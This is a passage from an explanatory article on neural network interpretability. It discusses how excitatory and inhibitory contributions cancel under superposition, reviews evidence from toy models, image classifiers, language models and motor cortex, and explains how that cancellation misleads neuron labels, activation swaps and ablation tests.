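When a downstream neuron reads a feature from many places, most of the interference can cancel without any neuron dedicated to removing it. Suppose it reads from $k$ places, and the wanted feature contributes +1 through each, while an unrelated feature contributes +1 or −1 at random. The wanted feature's contributions add up to $k$, while the unrelated feature's sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}$.

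For $k = 100$, the signal is 100 and the interference is typically about 10, for example from 55 positive contributions and 45 negative ones. For $k = 1$, the signal and interference would be equal in size. Dividing all the weights by 100 reduces the signal to 1 and the interference to about 0.1. The gross effect of the unrelated feature is then 1, as large as that of the wanted one, but roughly nine tenths of it cancels. An analyst who knew the sign of the unrelated feature's contribution through one of the 100 neurons could guess the sign of its net effect correctly only about 54% of the time.

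Interference adds up across features too. With four unrelated features present, its typical size is $\sqrt{4 \times 100} = 20$, so averaging works best when few features are present at once. It also depends on the signs being close to random. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes some support for this, an earlier heuristic analysis of a toy model with separate matrices for compressing features and reading them back. In that model, the overlaps between different features turned out to be small and to average zero. (Entries of the residual stream can have either sign. ReLU activations can't be negative, so in an MLP layer the minus signs have to come from the weights.)

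*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses averaging to show that a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons. The task is to compute the logical AND of every pair among $m$ on-or-off features. A single neuron can compute one of these as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 only if both features are on, but doing this for every pair takes $m(m-1)/2$ neurons. In the paper's more compact design, each neuron has a weight of 1 from a random subset of the features and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To read one AND, we average the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Other pairs also activate some of these neurons, but only a few of them if few features are on. Averaging dilutes this interference but doesn't cancel it, because all the weights are positive.

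They also proved that a layer with random weights is good enough, and its readout relies entirely on cancellation. The incoming weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the neurons have no biases. To read $x_1$ AND $x_2$, the readout gives a positive weight to each neuron whose weights from $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, and a negative weight of equal size to each neuron whose weights have different signs. The table shows the average activation in the two groups when the incoming weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other feature is on.

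| Features on | Neurons with matching signs | Neurons with opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

If only $x_1$ is on, a neuron's weight from $x_2$ doesn't affect its activation, so both groups fire equally on average and their contributions cancel. If both are on, weights with matching signs reinforce each other, and the positive group contributes more. Rescaling turns the 0.47 into 1, and the random error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons (ignoring logarithmic factors). Every neuron in the layer contributes to the readout of every AND, about half of them with a negative weight.

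*Compressed Computation* (2025) gives some evidence that training finds similar readouts. In its trained toy model of the same task, a dense combination of neurons approximates each AND, and freezing the first layer at random values led to a similar pattern of weights. However, Hänni and colleagues note that if a random layer makes every AND readable, being able to read a feature from a network is weak evidence that the network uses it. The theorems also describe what happens as networks become very large. For the compact design, Shi and colleagues calculate that with a million features, one logarithmic factor in the required width is about 25 billion, so the proof gives no practical estimate of how many neurons a layer needs.

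Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ such ANDs, if one architecture has to be able to compute any chosen list of them. The number of features that $n$ neurons can store is exponential in $n$. Computation is more limited because the weights have to specify which ANDs to compute, and $n$ neurons per layer have only about $n^2$ weights. Adler and Shavit came close to this limit with a design that gives each AND its own random set of neurons, called a code, and sends both inputs to every neuron in it. Codes overlap, so an extra layer averages over each code and cuts off the leftover noise. They constructed these weights by hand, which left open whether training would find anything similar.

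### Codes and inhibition in trained networks

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found that training does produce such weights, at least in small networks, and that the trained version adds inhibition. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output on a random formula that is true if both inputs are on in at least one of eight pairs. One pair is inputs 3 and 11.

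Adler and colleagues decoded the network from the signs of its weights alone. The two inputs of each pair had almost identical weights to the neurons that had a positive weight to the output. For example, inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, which are the code for that pair. Another pair, inputs 9 and 13, had the code 0, 6, 8 and 14. They call this arrangement feature channel coding, and it makes individual neurons ambiguous. Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four different pairs, and it responds about as strongly to inputs 3 and 4, which aren't a pair, as to inputs 3 and 11.

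When only inputs 3 and 4 are on, the formula is false, but neurons 0 and 4 still send some positive signal to the output. Neuron 3 offsets this signal because it has positive weights from both inputs and a strongly negative weight to the output. If inputs 3 and 11 are on instead, neuron 3 activates much less, because its weights from those two inputs have opposite signs. In general, the inhibitory neurons respond when only one input in a pair is on.

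The codes were clear enough for Adler and colleagues to recover whole formulas from the first layer's weights. They ignored the weights' signs and paired each input with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. This worked almost perfectly whenever the network was trained on enough examples to generalise. Ignoring the signs helps because paired inputs have matching weights to the excitatory neurons and opposite weights to the inhibitory ones, so without signs their weights match in both cases.

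In larger experiments, with formulas built from groups of four inputs, about half of the hidden neurons had negative weights to the output. The excitatory codes formed early in training, but in the most closely tracked case the error stayed high until the inhibitory neurons became more selective. A typical selective inhibitory neuron has incoming weights of (−1, −1, −1, 2) and a bias of 1. If all four inputs are on, its total is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 and it has no effect on the output. If one of the first three is off, the total is 1, and the neuron pushes the output towards "false". The number of inhibitory neurons also depended on the training data, and very few formed when 90% of the examples were true.

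### Functions that need subtraction

Some cancellation has nothing to do with superposition. The identity for multiplying two numbers, mentioned earlier, gives an example:

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

Suppose one upstream neuron computes $(x+y)^2$ and another computes $(x-y)^2$, and a downstream neuron gives them weights of 1/4 and −1/4. The $x^2$ and $y^2$ terms cancel, while each neuron contributes $xy/2$, so the sum is $xy$. If $x = 10$ and $y = 0$, both neurons have an activation of 100, and their contributions of +25 and −25 cancel.

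A different choice of neurons wouldn't help. Suppose any number of neurons each compute a square $(a_ix + b_iy)^2$, and the downstream neuron combines them with weights $c_i$. To get $xy$, the $x^2$ terms must vanish, which means that

$$\sum_i c_i a_i^2 = 0.$$

Since $a_i^2$ is never negative, the sum can be zero only if positive and negative terms cancel or if no neuron with a nonzero weight depends on $x$. The second case is impossible because the result has to depend on $x$.

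ReLU neurons face a similar constraint. The graph of a ReLU neuron's output can bend upwards but never downwards, and the same is true of any sum of such outputs with positive weights. A function that bends downwards anywhere therefore needs a negative weight. Take a unit that should respond only when $x$ is close to 1:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

This is 1 at $x = 1$ and falls to zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. At $x = 10$, the contributions are 10, −18 and 8, so the net effect is zero and the gross effect is 36. This kind of cancellation should persist however many neurons we add. A different architecture could avoid some of it. For instance, many current language models have layers that multiply two signals directly, which can compute a product without any squares.

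### Accidents of training

The network that learned eight pairs had 16 hidden neurons, enough to give each pair its own neuron with eight left over. Its codes still overlapped, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the overlap. Adler and colleagues suggest that overlapping solutions far outnumber non-overlapping ones, so training is more likely to reach an overlapping one and get stuck there. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs a proof or more evidence.

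*Incidental polysemanticity*, a research report by Lecomte and colleagues, describes one such accident. Before training, each feature is slightly correlated with many neurons by chance. In the toy model, a penalty on activations shrinks all of a feature's weights by the same amount, while the pressure to represent the feature makes each weight grow in proportion to its size. The largest weight therefore outgrows the others until only one neuron represents the feature. If the same neuron happens to have the largest weight for both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

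With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, the chance that any two features have their largest initial weights at the same neuron is $1/m$, so we should expect about $n^2/2m$ such collisions. In about half of them, the two weights have opposite signs. The neuron's activation then rises for one feature, say dogs, and falls for the other, say aeroplanes. The ReLUs at the output separate the two without error, so training does not push them onto different neurons. When the signs match, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. With 100 features and 100 neurons, this gives about 25 neurons with two features each. Collisions become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, and experiments in the toy model agreed with the prediction.

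However, the training data never contained two features at once. A commenter on the report predicted that the effect would shrink a lot, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes appeared together. Lecomte's team replied that unrelated features rarely appear together in practice, but agreed that this would be worth testing. The assumption that features never appear together matters even more for cancellation. The accident mixes features within a neuron, but it doesn't make contributions from different neurons cancel. That happens only if a later neuron has to respond to dogs but not aeroplanes, and must subtract the aeroplane contribution through another neuron.

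Other evidence suggests that the course of training can affect how mixed the neurons become. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), starting the neurons with negative biases produced a network about as monosemantic as the best one trained with a penalty on activations, and its loss was slightly lower. If starting conditions often have this kind of effect, retraining a network from different random weights should change which features share neurons, and therefore which contributions cancel, without changing performance much.

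A network with more neurons than it needs might also mix features because mixing makes its outputs larger. Suppose that no weight can exceed 1 and that two neurons without ReLUs carry features A and B to separate outputs. If each feature has its own neuron, it reaches its output with strength 1. If the neurons instead mix the features as in the earlier example, A drives them by (1, 1) and B by (1, −1), and the outgoing weights are the same numbers. A then reaches its output with strength 1 + 1 = 2, and B's contributions to that output still cancel. Loss functions that keep rewarding higher confidence in a correct answer favor this arrangement, called a symmetric mixture. A small network trained on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder) had something like it, and undoing the mixture left the outputs unchanged and made the weights sparse.

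The argument depends on a limit on individual weights. Under ordinary weight decay, the clean design has the same penalty as the mixture. With weights of $\sqrt2$, it also achieves a strength of 2, and the squares of its weights also add up to 8.

### What weight decay leaves behind

Weight decay spreads weight across redundant neurons. Suppose $k$ upstream neurons are identical copies and a downstream neuron's weights from them must sum to 1. The sum of squared weights is 1 if one copy gets all the weight, and it falls to its minimum of $1/k$ when each copy gets $1/k$. With 100 copies, each weight is 0.01, so an analyst might dismiss every one as negligible even though together they carry the whole signal. These weights all have the same sign, so they don't cancel.

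Decay also shrinks cancelling weights that don't affect the output. Suppose two identical neurons have weights of 5.5 and −4.5. The output depends only on the sum of the weights, which the loss keeps close to 1. The loss doesn't depend on their difference, which is 10, so decay can shrink it. If decay multiplies the difference by 0.999 at every step, then after 5,000 steps it is about 0.07. The weights are then roughly 0.53 and 0.47, which no longer cancel but produce the same output.

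When weight decay shrinks an inhibitory weight that removes interference, the returning interference raises the error and training restores most of the weight, so useful cancellation survives. The more similar two upstream neurons are, the greater the benefit must be to outweigh the decay penalty. If their activations differ only by a tenth of some feature, recovering that feature at full strength takes weights of 10 and −10, whose squares add up to 200. So if a network still has large contributions that cancel after long training with weight decay, they are probably useful.

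Weight decay doesn't always remove cancellation that the task doesn't require. Decay may have been too weak, or training too short, to remove what was left of the random starting weights. Decay can even favour such cancellation, as it did for the car detector trained without boats. It also acts on whole connections between neurons, so a weight that helps with one pair of features will remain even if it disturbs another pair. Researchers call the unwanted links that remain with it interference weights.

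## Has cancellation been seen in real networks?

Researchers have observed cancelling contributions in small trained networks, where they know what every input means. In large networks, they have found features that share neurons and neurons that receive strong excitation and strong inhibition at the same time, but they have rarely shown that the contributions of one known feature cancel.

### A car feature among dog detectors

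The best-known example comes from InceptionV1. In mixed4c, a layer in the later half of the network, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars, using the wheel and window detectors described earlier. In the next layer, the car signal goes to several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than to another clean car detector.

The network distinguishes cars from dogs in mixed4c, and only afterwards mixes them in neurons that respond to both. The mixing therefore doesn't seem to come from an inability to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues think it serves a purpose, presumably to free neurons for more important tasks.

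"Zoom In" shows how the car feature enters the dog neurons. It argues that a later layer can still recover "dog" accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear together, but it doesn't trace the weights that would do this. A later neuron could subtract the car signal through a negative weight from another neuron that carries it, which would be cancellation, or the car signal might be weak enough for a negative bias to cut it off. The example is good evidence for a distributed feature, but it doesn't show which of these happens.

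InceptionV1 also has inhibition with a more obvious purpose. Two mirrored sets of neurons detect dog heads facing left and right, and over several layers each set inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to a head facing either way. The negative weights between the two sets sharpen a distinction that the network uses, so we can't assume that inhibition in this network serves to cancel unwanted signals from shared neurons.

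### Splitting a neuron's input into excitation and inhibition

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied inhibition in image classifiers in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*. A slight majority of the weights in these networks are negative, but it is hard to learn what they do from the images that inhibit a neuron most. ReLU outputs zero whether a neuron's total is −1 or −100, so inhibition only matters when other inputs would have made the neuron fire. The most inhibiting images are also hard to interpret. In an experiment with 48 people, participants who had seen images that excite a feature could pick out another exciting image in every layer tested, but they were much worse at picking out the most inhibiting image, except in the first layer.

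Hamblin and colleagues looked instead for images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a neuron at once, which they call maximally tense. To find them, they estimated how much each upstream neuron contributes to the downstream total $f$. If $h_i$ is the upstream activation, the estimate is

$$s_i = h_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}.$$

When the two neurons are directly connected, the derivative is just the weight, and $s_i$ is the contribution defined earlier. When there are other layers between them, the derivative acts as the weight for that particular image. The positive and negative estimates are then added up separately:

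$$E^+ = \sum_i \max(0, s_i), \qquad E^- = \sum_i \max(0, -s_i).$$

The net contribution is $E^+ - E^-$, and the gross contribution is $E^+ + E^-$. For the car detector with weights (1/2, 1/2, −1/2), a picture of a dog gives the activations (1, 0, 1), so the contributions are 1/2, 0 and −1/2. $E^+$ and $E^-$ are both 1/2, so the net contribution is 0 and the gross contribution is 1.

The split is only useful if $E^+ - E^-$ follows the neuron's actual total. Hamblin and colleagues checked this for 20 randomly chosen outputs of several classifiers, using all the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The correlation was nearly perfect when they calculated the contributions at most hidden layers. It was much lower when they started from the pixels, and in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts activations. A high correlation is enough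 to find tense images, but the two quantities may still differ because $E^+ - E^-$ leaves out the biases. The method is therefore less suited to measuring an exact ratio of gross to net.

They applied the split to 3b:379, the curve detector from the first section. Its images fall into four groups.

| | Weak inhibition | Strong inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak excitation** | plain patches of colour | curves in the opposing orientation |
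| **Strong excitation** | curves in the preferred orientation | tense images |

Some tense images are easy to explain because they have a curve in the preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve in another. In others, the excitation and inhibition come from the same place, through different upstream neurons. This could be a single feature whose contributions cancel, or two features in the same spot, one exciting the neuron and one inhibiting it. The split between excitation and inhibition applies to the whole image, so it can't be used to tell which features produced each.

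### Toy networks with known features

Hamblin and colleagues tested whether a feature could produce this pattern in an unrelated neuron by training small networks on tasks where they knew all the features. The first was the absolute-value task from Elhage and colleagues' toy models, with six inputs and 12, 10, 8 or 6 hidden neurons. Each input was zero 99% of the time. After training, Hamblin's team switched on one input at a time and calculated $E^+$ and $E^-$ for every output.

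With 12 hidden neurons, enough for two per input, each input affected only its own output. In the narrower networks, inputs also caused a lot of excitation and inhibition in the other five outputs. Excitation exceeded inhibition only in the correct output, so it still fired. Since only one input was on, the excitation and inhibition both came from the same feature. This is direct evidence of cancellation, and it appeared when neurons became scarce, as the compression explanation predicts.

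The networks were hard to train, so Hamblin and colleagues trained each size from 1,000 random seeds and kept the best result. This favours clean solutions where they exist, so a typical network with 12 hidden neurons might be messier. The eight-pair network that Adler's team trained was messier even though it had spare neurons.

The second task was exclusive or (XOR). The network received six pairs of on-or-off inputs and had to report, for each pair, whether exactly one input was on. Two hidden neurons per pair are enough, for example

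$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

If one input is on, the neurons' contributions add up to 1 − 0 = 1. If both are on, they add up to 2 − 2 = 0, so they cancel even though no other pair of inputs uses these neurons. The trained network with 12 hidden neurons had the same kind of solution. When both inputs were on, a neuron that detects either input excited the output, and a neuron that detects both inputs together inhibited it.

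With fewer hidden neurons, inputs from unrelated pairs also caused excitation and inhibition that cancelled. In both cases $E^+$ and $E^-$ are large and nothing fires, so the measurement alone can't distinguish inhibition that computes XOR from inhibition that removes interference. We can separate them here only because we know which inputs each output should depend on. (The narrower networks also made larger errors as more features became active, which fits the earlier finding that such repairs fail when features appear together.)

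### The same images for many neurons

Nobody has such an answer key for a large image classifier, so Hamblin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of superposition in InceptionV1. If one feature activates many neurons in a layer, most neurons in the next layer will have both positive and negative weights from that group. An image with the feature should therefore excite and inhibit many of them at once, including neurons unrelated to the feature. This should happen more in deep layers, because early features such as edges appear in most images, and common features are less likely to share neurons.

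They took 20 random neurons from each layer. For each neuron, they selected one set of images with the highest activation and another with the highest gross contribution from the preceding layer. They then calculated the share of selected images that were distinct. With 100 images per neuron, this share is 1 when all 2,000 are different and 0.05 when every neuron has the same 100.

The most activating images scored close to 1 in every layer. For images with the highest gross contribution, the score fell substantially in deeper layers. Many of the same images therefore give deep neurons their strongest mixtures of excitation and inhibition, even when those neurons fire for different things. Directions found by clustering gave the same result as single neurons. Images in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 neurons tended to show one obvious subject, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency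 vehicle.

Hamblin and colleagues think these images contain one feature in superposition, since pictures with many different features would probably look busier. That is a reasonable guess, but a dog's face has eyes, fur, ears and a snout, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for such parts because it must distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. A picture that activates many of these neurons will have a high gross contribution to almost any downstream neuron, even if no single feature's contributions cancel. A useful control would be to select images only for strong overall activation in the preceding layer and see whether they overlap as much.

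Hamblin and colleagues also found that the images overlapped somewhat less when ranked by the square root of the summed squares of the contributions, which gives less weight to many small contributions. This suggests that the shared images act through many upstream neurons, but it fits both explanations because those neurons could carry one feature or several.

The test is therefore fairly good evidence that large opposing contributions are common in deep layers, but weak evidence that superposition causes them. To tell whether a particular inhibitory contribution is useful in itself, we would need to know how a network without shared neurons would compute the same feature. Hamblin and colleagues conclude that a clear account of inhibition in deep layers will probably require better ways to disentangle features.

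### Word pairs in language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) shows how signals from several ambiguous neurons can add up in language models. The study used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that may use only a few neurons, on seven openly available language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One set of probes looked for 21 compounds such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different together than apart. The models read the two words as separate tokens (units of text), so they have to combine them internally.

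At first, many single neurons looked like almost perfect detectors because they fired for a compound but not when either of its words appeared with a different word. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that respond to "social security" and mostly ignore the separate words. Other text can activate each neuron even more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. To see why, suppose that each neuron has an activation of 1 for "social security" and 2 for an unrelated phrase that the other two ignore. Each neuron alone responds more strongly to its unrelated phrase, but the sum is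 3 for "social security" and 2 for each unrelated phrase. Adding a bias of −2 and applying a ReLU then gives 1 for "social security" and 0 for the unrelated phrases.

This example needs no negative weights, so nothing cancels. Hänni's team used the same principle in their compact design for computing ANDs. Gurnee and colleagues also did the adding themselves, and did not show that a later neuron in the model reads these three neurons the same way. They believed the example was the first of superposition across neurons in a real language model. It remains good evidence for distributed features, but it doesn't show how the model removes interference.

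The weights offer some indirect evidence. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers tend to combine large incoming weights with strongly negative biases, as toy models of superposition predict. The middle layers seem to contain more dedicated neurons, such as one that responds to the word "return" only in Go code. If superposition is the main cause of cancellation, we should expect more cancellation in early layers, though nobody has tested this directly.

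Combinations of neurons can outperform single neurons for other reasons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female footballer, whom a model could represent with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football". That explanation fits "social security" less well, because the three neurons mostly don't respond to the words separately. Testing the words separately also helps rule out neurons that respond to a word wherever it occurs. Such neurons are a concern because *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer of its 12-layer models distinguished between senses of the same word.

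Later work supports the broader idea that early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) treats the compound-word neurons as part of the evidence for this idea. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) changed models' internal activations and found that every architecture tested merges split words mainly in its early layers. It also found that a single direction in the residual stream indicated whether a merge would succeed. But nobody appears to have repeated the three-neuron sum in a newer model or shown that it involves cancelling weights.

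### Motor cortex

The clearest biological case comes from monkeys that are shown where to reach but must wait for a signal. Neurons in motor cortex are already active during the wait, yet the arm muscles stay almost unchanged. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed that the neurons' effects on the muscles cancel. If one neuron excites a muscle and another inhibits it equally, both can become more active without moving the arm. The researchers fitted a linear map from cortical activity to muscle activity during movement, and its output was close to zero when they applied it to the waiting period. Most of the preparatory activity was in the map's null space, the set of activity patterns whose weighted sum is zero. However, the weights came from a statistical fit, and Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on the paper, points out that they needn't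 correspond to real connections. The monkeys also had to keep looking at the centre while they waited, which could have changed the activity. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* extended the analysis to many brain regions in animals trained to lick. The explanation may not hold for every kind of movement, though. For eye movements that follow a moving target, Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, found that preparatory firing predicts the movement, which is evidence against cancellation.

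### How much of the signal cancels?

Liu and colleagues measured the ratio of gross to net contribution in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They divided each first-layer neuron's influence on an output in two ways, into 128 parts (one per second-layer neuron) and into 16,384 parts (one per route through the second and third layers). They did this for all ten digits and all ten outputs.

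The ratio was roughly three times as large for the routes as for the coarser division. We would expect some increase from the finer division alone. Still, networks trained from three random seeds gave nearly identical distributions, so the amount of cancellation wasn't specific to one network. One neuron was active on images of the digit 3 but had almost no effect on the output for 3, because strong excitatory and inhibitory routes cancelled. Other neurons had little effect because all their routes were weak.

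These measurements follow one neuron's signal as it spreads out towards an output. The problem with reading a single weight arises where signals from many neurons meet, and the ratios in the two cases may differ. Liu and colleagues also studied an image transformer, tracking the signals that pass through an attention head in an early layer and another in a middle layer. In both layers, these signals added little to the output because excitation and inhibition were of similar size. This held for all four kinds of image they examined.

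Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, reports what looks like strong cancellation in a reasoning language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Mishra removed 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's effect with the sum of its neurons' separate effects. The group effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum, and in 90% of the groups it had the opposite sign.

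Mishra attributes this to cancellation, but if the neurons' effects simply added up, their signed sum would equal the group effect however much they cancelled. The mismatch must come from interactions between neurons or from measurement error. Error is a serious possibility because the median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, well below the noise floor of 0.0001. All 50 sums were negative, whereas random errors should produce both signs, but a small bias added up 100 times could explain the negative sums.

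Nobody appears to have published the ratio of gross to net effect across a large language model. Liu and colleagues' method quickly runs out of memory. They calculate that even for GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters, one table of how each number in one layer affects each number in another would take up 2.5 terabytes. Each layer has 768 numbers at each of 1,024 text positions, so the table would have about 620 billion entries.

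The weights alone would be much easier to handle. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons, so there are about 620 million virtual weights between neurons in different layers, which take up about 2.5 gigabytes. But to calculate a feature's net effect, we also need to know how strongly it drives each upstream neuron, which requires a nearly complete list of the model's features. A different list could give a different ratio, as in the dog and leash example. The calculation would also miss signals that travel between neurons through attention heads or other MLP layers.

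## How does cancellation mislead the usual tests of a single neuron?

Nobody can yet calculate net effects across a large language model, so researchers mostly study its neurons one at a time. They look at what activates a neuron, remove the neuron and see what changes, or use gradients to estimate the effect of removing it. Even when done correctly, each of these tests can give the wrong idea of how a feature affects the neurons downstream.

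### Strongest examples and written labels

The simplest test is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and look for what they have in common. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated this test with GPT-4. For each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activations and wrote a short label. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the label alone, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to OpenAI's announcement, over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

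Later labels are better. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about five cents each. They generated 25 candidate labels per neuron and kept the one that scored best. On 100 random neurons, their labels scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. They had trained the scoring model on similar labels, which might have favoured their own, but their labels also scored higher than the expert's with an untuned scorer (0.38 against 0.34).

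Even a perfect label only describes what activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter or might count sentences. Choi and colleagues likewise say that their labels cover "the what, not the how".

Perfect labels for every upstream neuron would solve much of the problem, because together they would fill in the table of neurons and features needed to calculate net effects. But cancellation makes that calculation very sensitive to omissions from the labels. Take the car neuron from the earlier example, which has weights of 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2 from neurons that respond to cars and dogs ($n_1$), cars and boats ($n_2$), and dogs and boats ($n_3$). Suppose cars activate $n_1$ a little more strongly than dogs do, so its top examples are all cars and its label is just "cars". An analyst who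 uses these labels to add up the effects of dogs will count only the −1/2 through $n_3$ and conclude that dogs inhibit the car neuron, when their net effect is about zero.

Labels based on top examples are likely to have such omissions. Choi and colleagues found that the neurons with the highest attribution for a model's behaviour sometimes had activations outside the range their labels describe. Llama's neurons are also harder to label because their activations can be negative, so each one has two labels. One neuron is strongly positive for phrases like "east coast" and strongly negative for places in the Pacific Northwest. If its weight to a downstream neuron is positive, it excites that neuron in the first case and inhibits it in the second.

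A neuron's label can also depend on which texts the analyst used. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) collected top examples from four datasets for neurons in BERT, an early language model. Within one dataset, a neuron often seemed to encode one simple concept. Across all four, people found an average of about 2.5 different patterns per neuron, where 1 would mean that the same label worked everywhere. Random directions in activation space were just as prone to this illusion, so a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

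Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activation space and the narrow range of sentences in any one dataset. They recommend using several datasets, which helps but isn't a guarantee. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and most of its sets of top examples included text from more than one collection. It also studied neurons that predict a particular next word, which may behave more consistently. Still, it acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations occur in only one kind of text.

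### Stricter tests of labels

A label can score highly and still be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL labels that had scored at least 0.8. They used sentences containing things each label covers, and other text that activates the neuron. On average, the neuron fired for 64% of the examples that its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of the examples that made the neuron fire. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Across the 300 labels, the original score barely correlated with accuracy (−0.1).

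They attribute this to the original score using only five top examples and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only for the year 2000 and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts will expose the mistake is only about 0.5%. EleutherAI, a research group that has built its own labelling tools, similarly argues that this kind of scoring mainly rewards a label for covering the cases where a neuron fires, so labels that are too broad can score well.

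Evaluations have since come to rely less on top examples. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) had crowd workers compare descriptions of neurons in image classifiers and found mostly similar trends in two architectures. It covered only a few models and a few, mainly late, layers. Better evaluations of this kind should catch labels like "cars" for a neuron that also responds to dogs, but they can't show what happens after the neuron's signal combines with those of other neurons.

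That requires changing activations. Huang and colleagues' second test swaps activations between two inputs. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, and we give it the activation it has in "The year after 2000 is", the answer should change to 2001. They tried this with groups of neurons on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses, times and places. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels usually did no better than random ones, with a partial exception for numbers. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure, about 1,300 neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

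This result doesn't show how much cancels. If many neurons carry the year, the ones left alone will still indicate 2023, whether or not any contributions have opposite signs. Another of their results supports this explanation. When they trained a linear classifier to detect a concept from 16 neurons with relevant labels, its F1 score (which combines the two kinds of accuracy above) was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons.

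Because of cancellation, a swap can also make the car neuron fire when neither picture contains a car. A picture of a boat gives the activations (0, 1, 1) and a picture of a dog gives (1, 0, 1), and the car neuron fires for neither. If we replace the boat's value of $n_1$ with the dog's, the activations become (1, 1, 1), the total is 1/2, and the car neuron fires. The swap keeps the boat's excitation through $n_2$ and adds the dog's excitation through $n_1$, but $n_3$ can cancel only one of them. Swapping all three neurons together avoids this.

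### Removing a neuron

Ablation means setting a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average, and recording what changes. The table shows the car neuron's output after its ReLU when we set different upstream neurons to zero.

| In the picture | Nothing removed | Without $n_1$ | Without $n_2$ | Without $n_3$ | Without $n_1$ and $n_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
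| boat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| car and dog | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

On the dog picture, removing $n_3$ makes the car neuron fire. Removing $n_1$ lowers the total to −1/2, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the output doesn't change. Removing both doesn't change it either. An analyst who tested one neuron at a time would therefore detect the inhibition from $n_3$ but miss the excitation from $n_1$ that it offsets. Before the ReLU, removing $n_1$ changes the total by −1/2 and removing $n_3$ changes it by +1/2, and removing both changes it by 0, the sum of the two effects.

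So $n_3$ does suppress the car neuron on this picture, but dogs don't inhibit the neuron, because a dog changes $n_1$ as well as $n_3$. If we add a dog to a picture of a car, the output stays at 1.

The result of an ablation also depends on the choice of pictures. Removing $n_3$ has no effect when all the pictures are of cars, so a study that used only those would leave it out of the car circuit. When the pictures include dogs and boats, the same ablation causes false alarms. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* warns about the usual practice of comparing a model's average score before and after an intervention, because the result can depend on the dataset's composition.

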